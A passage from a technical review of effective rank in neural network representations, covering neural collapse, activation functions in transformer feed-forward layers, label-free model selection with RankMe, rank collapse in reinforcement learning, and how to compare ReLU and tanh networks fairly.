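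In one comparison, representations collapsed further towards their class means in ReLU networks than in tanh networks. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained networks with five hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST and divided the variance within classes by the variance between class means. This ratio fell below 0.01 with ReLU and leaky ReLU, but levelled off between 0.01 and 0.05 with tanh and GELU.

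This ordering is the opposite of the one that Alleman and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. Rupa's ratio counts all remaining variance within classes, while kernel alignment depends mainly on the strongest directions. Suppose ten class means spread equally over nine directions, and the variance within classes spreads equally over the other 503. Target alignment is then above 0.999 at both of Rupa's limits, so it could not detect the difference. The measures of rank vary widely:

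| Measure, centred | Ratio 0.01 | Ratio 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Entropy effective rank, squared values | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Entropy effective rank, unsquared values | 100 | 216 |
| Threshold effective rank, 99%, unsquared values | 501 | 504 |

In practice, the variance within classes is unlikely to be spread so evenly, which would lower the values in the last two rows. But the example shows that a collapsed classifier can have a threshold effective rank close to its full width.

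### Why the reinforcement learning results differ

In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gulcehre and colleagues, tanh networks kept a higher effective rank, while many ReLU networks showed a late collapse in rank linked to dead units. Several differences between the supervised and reinforcement learning settings could explain the reversal, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

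A classifier with fixed labels can merge inputs that share a label without performing worse on its task, but a Q-learning network has to fit new targets in every round and may later need a distinction it has discarded. The continual-learning experiments by Dohare and colleagues fall between these settings, because each task has correct labels but the network starts it with weights adapted to the previous one. Rank and the ability to learn both declined in these experiments, which suggests that low rank becomes harmful when the targets change, whether or not training involves rewards.

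The number of dimensions a representation needs depends partly on the network's outputs. One binary label requires one dimension, and ten classes require nine. An Atari agent estimates a value for each of up to 18 actions, and these values vary with the state of the game. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained networks to predict several numbers and found that the stable rank of the collapsed layers matched that of the targets. On one dataset with four almost perfectly correlated targets, the stable rank of those layers was close to one. By contrast, Gowda and Mittal found that the rank of the targets had no effect on the lowest-rank layer. However, half of the runs in that analysis started from rank-one weights, and many never learned the task, so their result is weak evidence about successful networks.

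Supervised ReLU networks can fit their data while keeping most of their units alive, unlike the Atari networks that collapsed late. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST. Once the networks fit the data closely, the outputs of the first two hidden layers still had an exact rank of at least 93% of the maximum, so at most about nine of the 128 units in either layer could have been dead.

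Effective rank can change abruptly during training after a long stable period, even when the data stay the same. In the small network that Haggi-Mani and Rish trained on artificial sequences, the effective rank after the third block stayed near 8 for the first 8,000 training steps, then fell to 3.4 by step 10,000. Rupa's networks classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but with the standard classification loss they had not collapsed after 600 epochs. They collapsed only when Rupa switched to a squared-error loss after 200 epochs. The result of a comparison between ReLU and tanh could therefore depend on when training stops and which loss is used.

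Alleman and colleagues used a centred measure dominated by strong directions, while the threshold measure used by Gulcehre and colleagues gives weak directions much more influence. Suppose 512 tanh units all switch between −1 and +1 with a binary label, and each also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The participation ratio is 1.005, because almost all the variance lies along the label direction, but the threshold effective rank is 503. A tanh layer can therefore appear to avoid rank collapse under the threshold measure even when its activations almost entirely reflect the labels.

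## Effective rank in transformer feed-forward layers

Transformers apply activation functions such as ReLU and GELU inside their feed-forward blocks, so the effect of these functions on rank is easiest to see there. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) measured this effect throughout training in language models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In these models, the activation function usually raised effective rank, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the rest of the network.

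### Two measuring points in each block

Each transformer layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the block works as follows:

1. A weight matrix expands the token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072. These are the pre-activations.
2. The activation function turns each of the 3,072 numbers into a post-activation.
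3. A second weight matrix contracts the result to 768 numbers, which the network adds to the residual stream.

Jha and Reagen record activations for the same tokens before and after step 2. At both points, they subtract each unit's mean and compute the covariance matrix over all tokens in a training batch. From its eigenvalues they calculate the participation ratio and the entropy, which is the logarithm of the entropy effective rank on squared singular values. They also score how concentrated the variance is in the largest eigenvalues, from 0 when all eigenvalues are equal to nearly 1 when one direction holds all the variance.

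The centred rank can't exceed 768 before the activation function, but it can reach 3,072 after it.

### GELU and ReLU

Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. With both GELU and ReLU, the participation ratio and the entropy were higher after the activation function than before it, and the variance was less concentrated in the largest eigenvalues. With GELU, the final post-activation participation ratio in the median layer was 1,002, about a third of the width. That is more than the 768 dimensions the pre-activations can occupy, so GELU must have spread the data into additional dimensions. These dimensions contain no new information about the input, because the post-activations depend only on the pre-activations.

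Effective rank settled earlier with ReLU but ended higher with GELU. GELU also had the lower perplexity, 2.714 against 2.774 for ReLU. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Before training, the centred participation ratios of wide ReLU and GELU layers are almost the same, which suggests that the gap in effective rank develops during training.

This order doesn't hold in MLP-Mixer, an image classifier with feed-forward blocks but no attention, where ReLU gave the higher participation ratio. It is unclear whether ReLU also made the classifier more accurate. *NerVE* reports in its text that the combination of activation functions with the highest rank also had the highest accuracy, but its accuracy table lists 66.99% for that combination and 67.86% for another.

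The placement of normalization can affect effective rank more than the choice of activation function. The GPT-2 model above normalizes the input to each block. When Jha and Reagen instead normalized after adding each block's output to the residual stream, the median participation ratio fell from 1,002 to 240, with GELU in both cases. After GELU, tokens late in a sequence also had about twice the participation ratio of early ones, although the two groups hardly differed before GELU.

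### How closely rank follows perplexity

Jha and Reagen also varied the width of the feed-forward layers from 768 to 6,144 units. Across the eight widths, the correlation between final participation ratio and perplexity was −1.00 with GELU and −0.97 with ReLU. But wider networks have more parameters and a higher maximum rank, so participation ratio and perplexity would be correlated even if rank had no effect on perplexity.

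Within a single run, the participation ratio after GELU also correlated strongly with the loss, at −0.94 for the standard width, but two quantities that change steadily during training usually do. The correlation weakened to −0.24 when Jha and Reagen used a random half of the tokens. They attribute this to poor sampling of low-variance directions, but the participation ratio gives those directions little weight.

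The participation ratio changed by 30% when computed on half of the tokens, but by only 10% on a tenth of them. If having too few tokens were the only cause, the smaller sample should have the larger error, so something else must contribute. Values such as 1,002 are therefore rough.

A higher effective rank doesn't always come with better predictions. Jha and Reagen compared ways of constraining the feed-forward weights in GPT-2 models without the usual normalization layers. One constraint pushed the participation ratio above 600 but gave a worse perplexity (3.122) than another that kept the ratio near 200 (3.000). Jha and Reagen acknowledge that their measures don't directly predict performance on practical tasks.

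### Networks without normalization

GELU and ReLU differ much more when the normalization layers are missing.

| Activation function | Perplexity with normalization | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 2.714 | 3.223 |
| ReLU | 2.774 | 2.988 |
| Leaky ReLU, learned slope | not reported | 3.081 |

In the first six blocks of the GELU network, the spectrum was almost the same before and after the activation function, with nearly all the variance in a few directions. In the first two blocks of the ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, the activation function multiplied the participation ratio by roughly 20 to 300. Such large increases were possible only because the pre-activations varied almost entirely along a few directions.

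Jha and Reagen connect GELU's failure to early attention steps that spread attention too evenly over the tokens. The size of the pre-activations could also contribute. GELU is nearly linear for small inputs, so it can add few new directions when the pre-activations are small, whereas ReLU has the same kink at any scale. This second explanation is an inference, and it can't be tested with the *NerVE* measures, which don't depend on scale.

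### The effect of the optimizer

The size of the increase also depends on the optimizer. Jha and Reagen trained a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text with AdamW, Muon and Dion, which is related to Muon.

| Optimizer | Participation ratio before activation | Increase at activation | Participation ratio after activation, middle layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | collapses in early layers | largest | lowest | 33.24 |
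| Dion | intermediate | intermediate | intermediate | 27.68 |
| Muon | highest | smallest | highest | 25.68 |

With AdamW, the spectrum is collapsed before the activation function, which partly restores it, while with Muon the spectrum is already well spread and the activation function changes it little. A large increase in effective rank therefore does not indicate a good activation function or a good network. The perplexities had the same order in a 160-million-parameter model at two context lengths, but the choice of optimizer affects much more than rank, so the better predictions may have other causes.

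### Gated units

Many current models use gated units instead of plain GELU or ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted kind and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. In *NerVE*, the "before" measurement of a SwiGLU block covers only the pre-activations that enter SiLU, not the second set that multiplies the result. A change in rank across the block therefore combines the effects of SiLU and the multiplication.

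In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) applied the same centred measures to SwiGLU models with 70 to 250 million parameters. The table compares the median layer of the 130-million-parameter model with that of the GELU network from *NerVE*.

| Feed-forward width | GPT-2, GELU: participation ratio | LLaMA-style, SwiGLU: participation ratio | LLaMA-style, SwiGLU: entropy effective rank, squared values |
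|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 292 | 14 | 135 |
| 1,536 | 573 | 30 | 442 |
| 3,072 | 1,002 | 25 | 582 |
| 6,144 | 1,822 | 53 | 1,257 |

At a width of 3,072, the GELU network's participation ratio is 40 times that of the gated network. Gating may not be the reason, because the models also differ in training data (code for one, web text for the other), architecture and training length. But the table shows that a gated unit, which largely avoids the mean spike before training, doesn't guarantee a high centred participation ratio after training.

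The 2025 paper concludes that extra width mostly adds weak directions. In the 130-million-parameter model, the entropy effective rank grew roughly in proportion to width, while the participation ratio grew as width to the power 0.60. The uncertainty in that exponent is ±0.41, and it is larger for the other two model sizes, so none of the fits rules out proportional growth. In the GELU network, the participation ratio rose 6.2-fold as the width rose eightfold.

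Severe collapse is much easier to identify. In a 250-million-parameter SwiGLU model with normalization after each addition, widening the feed-forward layers from 768 to 2,048 units reduced the participation ratio to about 3 or less within a few thousand steps. The wider model's final perplexity was 1,428, compared with 27.1 for the narrower model. Weight normalization, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, prevented the collapse and lowered perplexity to 25.1.

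Rank measurements cover only some of the activation functions in use. *NerVE*, for example, doesn't test squared ReLU, which the Nemotron-3 architecture uses. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares squared ReLU with SwiGLU and finds about 1% lower training loss with SwiGLU. For squared ReLU before training, the formulas for random layers give an uncentred stable rank of at most 6. But they also predict a flatter centred spectrum than ReLU's, because the linear part of squared ReLU supplies only 51% of the variance, compared with 73% for ReLU.

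### Why stable rank can be low in the same kind of layer

Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured feed-forward post-activations in NanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, while training it with Muon. The stable rank stayed far below its maximum of 3,072 in every block. This seems to conflict with a participation ratio of about 1,000 in a GPT-2 layer of the same width.

The difference can come entirely from the calculation. Jha and Reagen subtract the mean and use a measure that depends on the whole spectrum, while Davis and Drusvyatskiy keep the mean and divide the sum of squares by the part in the largest direction. The table gives the possible range for each measure when the centred participation ratio is 1,002 and the mean activation vector accounts for 20% of the uncentred sum of squares, which is close to GELU's share before training.

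| Measure | Mean removed | Mean kept |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1,002 | 20 to 25 |
| Stable rank | 32 to 1,002 | 4.4 to 5 |

*NerVE* includes a centring step in its equations but omits it from its pseudocode. By the same arithmetic, an uncentred participation ratio could reach 1,002 only if the mean accounted for about 3% or less of the total squared activation, so the published value of 1,002 almost certainly comes from centred data.

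The calculation proves that the two results are compatible, but neither paper reports both measures for the same trained network. The claim that the mean causes the low stable rank in the trained NanoGPT is also an inference, because Davis and Drusvyatskiy's proofs assume random weights or Gaussian inputs, and their plots of the trained model show the stable rank without separating out the mean.

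Measurements from another model, Qwen3-0.6B, support the inference. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided the length of the mean activation vector by the root-mean-square length of the activation vectors. The square of this ratio is the mean's share of the squared total, which caps the stable rank. The ratio generally rose during training, and the mean stayed closely aligned with the largest singular direction. Late in training, most of the amplification occurred in the feed-forward path. The support is indirect because their main example is the input to a feed-forward block rather than its post-activations.

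However, stable rank can be low even after the mean is subtracted. The SwiGLU layer with a centred participation ratio of 25 must have a centred stable rank between 5 and 25.

It is still unclear whether gated units keep a higher stable rank than plain ones after training. Davis and Drusvyatskiy discuss an earlier experiment that replaced Adam with Muon in a 160-million-parameter model. Using Muon only for the matrix that follows the activation function gave 62% of the full improvement without gating but only 27% with it. They suggest that gated activations may have a higher stable rank, which would reduce Muon's advantage for that matrix, but they don't test this in large trained transformers.

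### Rank over pretraining

Studies of language-model pretraining often measure the vectors passed between layers instead of the feed-forward activations. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy effective rank of the last token's representations in the final layer. They used squared singular values and measured successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

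While the loss fell almost steadily, the rank dropped sharply as the learning rate ramped up, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again. During the rise, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement on trivia questions came later, as the rank fell. The researchers describe these links as correlations. They saw the same three phases in intermediate layers, and the rank in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have gone through further rises and falls later.

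The phases don't require a nonlinear activation function. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a linear model where some tokens were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When either condition was removed, the final fall disappeared. A rise or fall in effective rank during pretraining is therefore evidence about GELU or SwiGLU only if a matched network with another activation function behaves differently.

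Weak directions still mattered to the trained models. Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell to 22.5% when Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of its representation, and to 31.8% when they kept only the 50 strongest. When they instead removed the ten strongest, accuracy was 84.9%. The participation ratio or stable rank of this representation would mostly describe the strongest directions, which are hardly needed for the task.

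Training data also affects rank. *Logic Before Language* (2026) finds a broadly similar rise and fall in rank, but the timing differs between layers. Models trained first on formal logic had much lower rank in the middle and later stages of language training.

### Rank across layers

Effective rank can fall and then rise within a single pass through a network. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia models of several sizes, on prompts where the model chooses between candidate answers. When placeholders of similar length replaced the candidate answers, the middle layers still compressed the representation, but the later layers showed less of the structure associated with comparing answers.

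The pattern depends on the data and on attention as well as on the feed-forward blocks. Haggi-Mani and Rish compared GELU networks with and without attention on artificial sequences with 16 tokens. On the slow chain, where earlier tokens remain informative for longer, attention raised the first layer's effective rank above 16, the limit without attention, and the rank stayed high in later layers. On the fast chain, the network with attention collapsed to much the same low-rank representation as the one without it.

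## Using effective rank to judge or select models

Among models trained with the same method, a low effective rank can reveal failed runs without labelled data, but a higher rank does not generally mean a better model. The evidence comes mainly from self-supervised image models, where researchers use rank to choose training settings, and from reinforcement learning, where the link between rank and scores depends heavily on which runs are compared.

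### Choosing image models without labels

Self-supervised methods train a network without labels, for example by rewarding similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. A network could meet that goal by giving the same output for every photograph, so each method needs a way to prevent this collapse. These safeguards can partly fail, leaving outputs that vary along only a few dimensions. The training loss often doesn't reveal this, so developers usually tune the settings by training classifiers on labelled images.

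*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing the run with the highest effective rank. It applies the entropy formula to the unsquared singular values of the projector's outputs. The projector is a small network that sits on top of the main network during training and that developers then discard. Later tasks use the main network's outputs.

The experiments by Garrido and colleagues cover 110 models, five training methods and 11 datasets. Within each method, they varied settings such as the learning rate and loss-term weights. They estimated each rank from 25,600 images, or 12.5 images for each of the projector's usual 2,048 outputs.

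The RankMe paper compared the run with the highest effective rank to the run with the best ImageNet validation accuracy in nine sweeps, each varying one setting. With classifiers trained on the projector outputs, the highest-rank run was 0.3 percentage points less accurate on average and 1.3 points less accurate in the worst case. Averaged over the other datasets, it was 0.2 points behind. Selecting by α-ReQ, an older label-free measure, once gave a run 23.5 points below the best. With classifiers trained on the main network's outputs, the average gap for the highest-rank run was also less than half a point.

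### Why rank should matter

A linear classifier can add at most one dimension to its input, through its constant term. If the representation has too few dimensions for the number of classes, no weights can fit the labels exactly. Garrido and colleagues conclude that the best achievable training accuracy rises with rank and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

This argument applies to exact rank, not effective rank, because a classifier can amplify weak directions. The theory therefore justifies concern about complete collapse, but only experiments can show whether an effective rank of 900 is better than one of 600.

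Extending the argument to new data requires three more assumptions, which they checked empirically. They found that test accuracy rose with training accuracy, that accuracy on the main network's outputs rose with accuracy on the projector's outputs, and that a model's effective rank on ImageNet predicted its effective rank on other datasets, with correlations above 0.99.

The RankMe paper describes high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best run of one method did not have the highest rank. The paper also warns against using RankMe to compare different training methods, because rank is only one of the factors that affect accuracy.

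### Tests on other training methods

*IdEst* tested RankMe against three rivals:

- α-ReQ fits a power law to the covariance eigenvalues and prefers an exponent near 1.
- LiDAR, as *IConE* (2026) explains, computes an effective rank after comparing the variation between images with the variation among altered copies of the same image. It therefore needs to know how the training method alters images.
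- The IdEst measure estimates intrinsic dimension from minimum spanning trees and prefers the lowest value.

The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the run that each measure chose from all the runs of a training method.

| Training method | Worst and best run | α-ReQ | RankMe | LiDAR | IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5%, 69.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| DINO | 48.4%, 69.1% | 58.6% | 63.6% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
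| I-JEPA | 49.0%, 66.5% | 49.0% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

RankMe identified the best VICReg run, which is unsurprising because VICReg's training loss encourages outputs to spread over many dimensions. It worked less well on I-JEPA, which learns to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image. The *IdEst* paper attributes this to RankMe mainly detecting collapse, which is less of a problem for I-JEPA.

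In nine sweeps that each varied a single setting, selecting by RankMe gave the best run four times and the worst run four times. It gave the best run when changes to VICReg's weight decay moved accuracy between 37.5% and 69.1%, but the worst in a sweep where accuracy ranged only from 65.5% to 67.2%. RankMe can therefore help avoid a very poor setting without helping to choose among good ones.

Rank can also help to choose a layer within one model, though its advantage over always using the last layer was modest in tests by Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues. On average, the last layer scored 2.49 points below the best layer, and the layer with the highest RankMe scored about one point above the last layer. Choosing by RankMe did better than using the last layer in eight of 21 comparisons, the same in nine and worse in four.

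*Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) cites Diff-eRank, a 2024 measure for large language models. Diff-eRank is a model's effective rank before training minus its effective rank after training. A larger drop counts as better, whereas under RankMe a higher rank does.

### Comparing models of different widths

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which uses 260 image models, most of them from public repositories. It gives the Spearman correlation between RankMe and accuracy on six datasets. This correlation compares how the two measures order the models and runs from −1 to 1. Across all models, it was between 0.09 and 0.46. Within single architecture families, it was much stronger, and statistically significant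 in 23 of 24 cases.

Much of the correlation's strength may come from differences in layer width. Models in the same family can differ severalfold in the number of units in their last layer, and a wider layer can reach a higher rank. The table shows how the correlation changes when RankMe is divided by width. Asterisks mark statistically significant values.

| Architecture | CIFAR-100, RankMe | CIFAR-100, divided by width | EuroSAT, RankMe | EuroSAT, divided by width |
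|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.82* | 0.27 | 0.78* | −0.39 |
| RegNet | 0.90* | −0.54* | 0.80* | −0.83* |
| ResNet | 0.84* | −0.42 | 0.55* | −0.77* |
| Vision transformer | 0.60* | 0.11 | 0.61* | −0.39* |

The negative correlations may come from dividing by width, not from any benefit of using a smaller share of it. On artificial spectra with power-law decay, Arputharaj and colleagues found that RankMe grows more slowly than width, so the ratio of RankMe to width falls as layers widen, even if the decay rate stays the same. If wider models are also more accurate, this alone creates a negative correlation between the ratio and accuracy. Comparing models of equal width would avoid both problems.

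RankMe also did poorly on self-supervised models, the kind it was designed for. Among the 32 in the comparison, its correlation with accuracy was significant on only two of the six datasets, while the correlation for the stable rank of the centred outputs was significant on all six, ranging from 0.37 to 0.89. The comparison does not test the original proposal, because it mixed training methods and used the outputs of the main network instead of the projector. But it does reflect the choice people face when picking a model from a public repository, where the projector is rarely available.

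The most consistent predictor was the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension. Lower estimates were associated with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.76, and on five of them after adjustment for the number of parameters. Within the ResNet family, however, the correlation was significant on only two datasets. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used a different nearest-neighbour estimate to compare layers, and its correlation with performance ranged from −0.94 to +0.96 depending on the model and task. Intrinsic dimension therefore isn't a universal score either.

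### Rank and game scores

Kumar and colleagues first made the case for high rank in reinforcement learning, where they often saw scores fall as the rank collapsed. Gulcehre and colleagues tested how widely that association holds. In a narrow set of Atari runs, with one algorithm, small batches and a limited range of learning rates, networks with a higher threshold effective rank scored better. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best in the narrow set, and some with a high rank scored badly.

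The activation function accounts for part of this. They split 256 configurations of an offline deep Q-learning agent by activation function, then compared the scores of runs above and below various quantiles of effective rank. The table gives the differences in normalized game score with 95% confidence intervals.

| Game and activation | Split at 25% | Split at the median | Split at 75% | Split at 95% |
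|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar, ReLU | 1.654 ± 0.150 | 1.146 ± 0.163 | 1.105 ± 0.256 | 1.688 ± 0.564 |
| Gravitar, tanh | 0.028 ± 0.090 | 0.185 ± 0.118 | 0.242 ± 0.167 | 0.054 ± 0.265 |
| Asterix, ReLU | 0.079 ± 0.018 | 0.089 ± 0.025 | 0.112 ± 0.040 | 0.110 ± 0.085 |
| Asterix, tanh | −0.014 ± 0.004 | no significant gain | −0.005 ± 0.006 | 0.020 ± 0.017 |

Runs with higher rank scored significantly better in all eight comparisons for ReLU but in three of eight for tanh, where the differences were much smaller. The paper lists the difference for the median split for tanh on Asterix as 0.009 ± 0.005, with a p-value of 0.996. In this table, a p-value that high normally accompanies a negative difference, so the entry may be missing a minus sign.

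Dead units could plausibly explain the contrast. In a ReLU network, they lower both the rank and the agent's score, so rank indicates the damage. In a tanh network, rank may vary for reasons that affect the score less.

### Why the score differences are not effects of rank

Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences average treatment effects, a term from controlled experiments, but they didn't set the rank directly. They changed settings such as the learning rate, measured the resulting rank and sorted the runs by it. They acknowledge that the differences may not measure the effect of rank on scores.

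Suppose, for example, that a good learning rate gives a rank of 300 and a score of 1.0, while a bad one gives a rank of 50 and a score of 0.2. Runs above the median rank then score 0.8 higher, even if rank has no influence on the score. In that case, raising the rank of the bad runs by some other means would not improve their scores.

One of their experiments comes closer to such an intervention by adding an auxiliary loss called CURL, which trains the network to match each game image with a randomly altered copy of itself. With a very large weight on this loss, the rank did not collapse, but the scores got worse. Moderate weights changed neither the rank nor the scores much. Gulcehre and colleagues speculate that a heavily weighted loss keeps the network from ignoring irrelevant parts of the image. The experiment shows that preserving rank isn't enough to preserve performance, but high rank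 itself may not have caused the lower scores, since a large auxiliary loss also competes with the main objective.

Higher rank also went with lower scores in other comparisons from the same study. Behaviour cloning kept a much higher rank than deep Q-learning but scored lower, partly because an agent that imitates the recorded player can't do much better than that player. In a related setting, where one agent learns from the games of another, the Adam optimizer gave better scores than RMSProp but a lower rank. The copied agent whose rank rose with Monte Carlo returns also saw its score fall.

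The singular-value penalty used by Kumar and colleagues is the most direct intervention available, and it generally raised both rank and scores. But it also limits the largest singular value, so the higher scores could come from better-controlled activations rather than from the added dimensions.

### Choosing a learning rate by rank

Even if rank has no effect of its own, it could be useful for choosing a model. Offline reinforcement learning needs such a tool because testing an agent in its real environment may be costly or unsafe. Gulcehre and colleagues trained ReLU networks on nine Atari games with 12 learning rates, a setting where they already knew that rank and scores were correlated. They chose the learning rate with either the highest effective rank or the fewest dead units.

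They judged each choice by its simple regret, which measures how far the chosen agent falls short of the best one, so lower is better. The paper describes 1 as the best choice and 0 as the worst, but this appears to be reversed, because it also calls a regret of 0.24 good and one of 0.45 poor.

| Selection rule | Mean regret after 2 million updates | Mean regret after 20 million updates |
|---|---|---|
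| Highest effective rank | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |

Effective rank did better than the dead-unit count early in training but worse later. By 20 million updates, the rank had collapsed at most learning rates, so it barely distinguished between them. The dead-unit count probably did poorly early on because networks that learn very slowly have hardly changed by then and so have few dead units.

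The averages alone make the reversal look more certain than it is. The ± values are standard errors over five random seeds, and if the two rules' errors are independent, each gap is only a little larger than its standard error. Even so, someone without access to scores would not know which rule to trust at a given point in training. Gulcehre and colleagues consider both unreliable for general use, though worth monitoring in ReLU networks.

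### The case for low rank

Another line of research associates good performance with low rank. In 2021, Huh and colleagues reported that deep networks tend to find solutions whose representations have a low effective rank, a tendency they called the low-rank simplicity bias. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) summarizes their conjecture that, as depth increases, a larger share of the functions a network can represent map inputs to low-rank representations. Low-rank solutions often generalize well on natural data.

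A later analysis supports the first half of this view more than the second. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied deep linear classifiers trained without an explicit weight penalty. The effective rank of the final class scores fell as they added layers.

This happens because the product of several matrices of fixed size can be larger when they use fewer dimensions. Suppose five matrices are multiplied, and the squared singular values of each sum to 1. If each matrix has r equal singular values of 1/√r, in matching directions, the square root of the sum of the product's squared singular values is r⁻². For ten classes, neural collapse uses nine dimensions and gives 1/81. Placing the classes around a circle uses two dimensions and gives 1/4, about 20 times as much. The larger product gives larger class scores, which make the classifier more confident,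 so training can reduce the loss further with the circle even though neighbouring classes are closer together in angle.

The lower loss comes from confidence rather than from better separation of the classes. Garrod and colleagues suggest that these lower-rank solutions may therefore generalize worse than neural collapse. They also find that large width pushes randomly initialized networks towards higher rank, which may explain why practical networks so often reach neural collapse instead. The model provides little evidence about which activation function would produce the lower rank, because it is linear and can freely adjust the representation of each training example.

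This result suggests a way to reconcile the two views. For a ten-class classifier, compressing the representation to nine dimensions can remove irrelevant variation, while compressing it to two makes the classes harder to tell apart. A self-supervised model has to work on tasks that its developers don't yet know, so keeping extra dimensions makes more sense.

Theory doesn't settle how much compression is best. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) derives an upper bound on the error on new data that is tighter when the weight matrices have low rank, but it states that no generally accepted theoretical account of low rank's role in generalization is known. The bound also concerns weights rather than activations. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* cites earlier work in which an extreme preference for simple solutions reduced accuracy on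 data unlike the training set.

The evidence on robustness is just as mixed. In Gulcehre and colleagues' tests, the deep Q-learning agents had lower rank than the behaviour-cloning agents but kept more of their score when the game images were shifted or rescaled. But *The Grokked Illusion* associates higher effective rank in attention and feed-forward layers with greater robustness to injected noise.

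Deliberately raising the rank has also had mixed benefits. Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026), in *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, added a loss term that encourages varied, non-redundant features. The term kept the effective rank higher throughout the network but helped some diagnostic tasks more than others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data*, report an effective rank of 86.4, compared with 38.2 for supervised training, and better linear classifiers. Their method also changed the training objective in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to rank alone.

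### When to act on a low rank

Effective rank is most useful for flagging possible problems among runs that share a training method, architecture, width and activation function. A value near 1, or far below those of the other runs, is worth investigating. For a classifier, a natural reference point is the number of classes minus one. A classifier with a lower effective rank may still work, because weak directions in the representation can separate the classes. A quick test on labelled examples will show whether they do.

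Among runs that have not collapsed, a higher rank is a poor reason to prefer one over another. If even a few labels are available, using rank to discard the obvious failures and labelled accuracy to choose among the rest is safer. Without labels, the run with the highest rank is a reasonable choice for joint-embedding methods such as VICReg, where collapse is the main danger. For a new training method, it is worth checking that accuracy rises with rank on a similar labelled dataset before relying on rank.

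Effective rank is a poor basis for choosing between a ReLU network and a tanh network, since the tanh agents Kooi and colleagues trained had higher rank than the ReLU agents but lower scores.

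## Comparing activation functions fairly and tracing a drop to its cause

A ReLU network and a tanh network may differ in effective rank only because one of them trained badly. A careful comparison rules this out, and a series of quick checks can then trace any remaining difference, or a drop within a single run, to its cause.

### Designing the comparison

Both networks should process the same fixed inputs, with the same number of rows, because a small sample lowers the rank.

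The learning rate should be tuned separately for each activation function, because a shared rate may suit one function and leave the other undertrained or full of dead units. In the Atari experiments by Gulcehre and colleagues, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the final rank almost as much as replacing ReLU with tanh. Each function should be tested at the same number of learning rates, and the best rate should be chosen by loss or score, never by rank. Plotting rank against learning rate for both functions shows whether one has a higher rank across the range or only reaches similar ranks at different learning rates.

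Five seeds per function is a reasonable minimum, with a rule for failed runs fixed in advance. Without that rule, anyone who excludes runs after seeing their ranks can choose the result. Oskin separated eight runs of one transformer into good runs and failures by quality alone. The five good runs had perplexities of 19.0 to 19.7, and the three failures, all low-rank, had perplexities of 21.6 to 39.5.

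After the same number of steps, two networks can be at different stages of learning if one learns faster, and rank can change a lot during training. The comparison should therefore also use the checkpoints where each network first reaches the same held-out loss. If the gap in rank disappears there, the activation function changed the speed of learning rather than the rank at a given level of performance. In deep Q-learning, it is better to match checkpoints by game score than by loss because the targets keep changing.

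Matching by loss also excludes networks that never trained. Gowda and Mittal found 18 plain convolutional networks, out of 192, whose stable rank stayed above 1.5 throughout. All 18 used a periodic activation function and failed to train because their gradients had vanished. Comparing networks at equal training steps would have favoured these 18 because of their high stable rank.

### Centring first

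The quickest check is to recompute the rank with centred columns. If most of the gap disappears, a mean spike caused it.

It also helps to record the mean's share of the sum of squared activations. A share of 90%, for example, limits the uncentred stable rank to about 1.1.

### Dead units and rank per live unit

The next step is to count the live units. A ReLU unit is live if it is positive on at least one input. For tanh, a standard deviation above 0.02 is a reasonable test, close to the one Kooi and colleagues used.

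The number of units counted as dead depends on the sample. In the image classifiers of *Topological Neural Collapse*, between 51% and 79% of the units in one layer were dead for some classes and active for others, so a sample that omits classes overstates the number of dead units. In one experiment from *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead units fell during training, partly because the evaluation set grew from 5 classes to 100 and gave each unit more chances to fire. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a unit as dead only after 10,000 training steps without activity, which cover at least ten million tokens.

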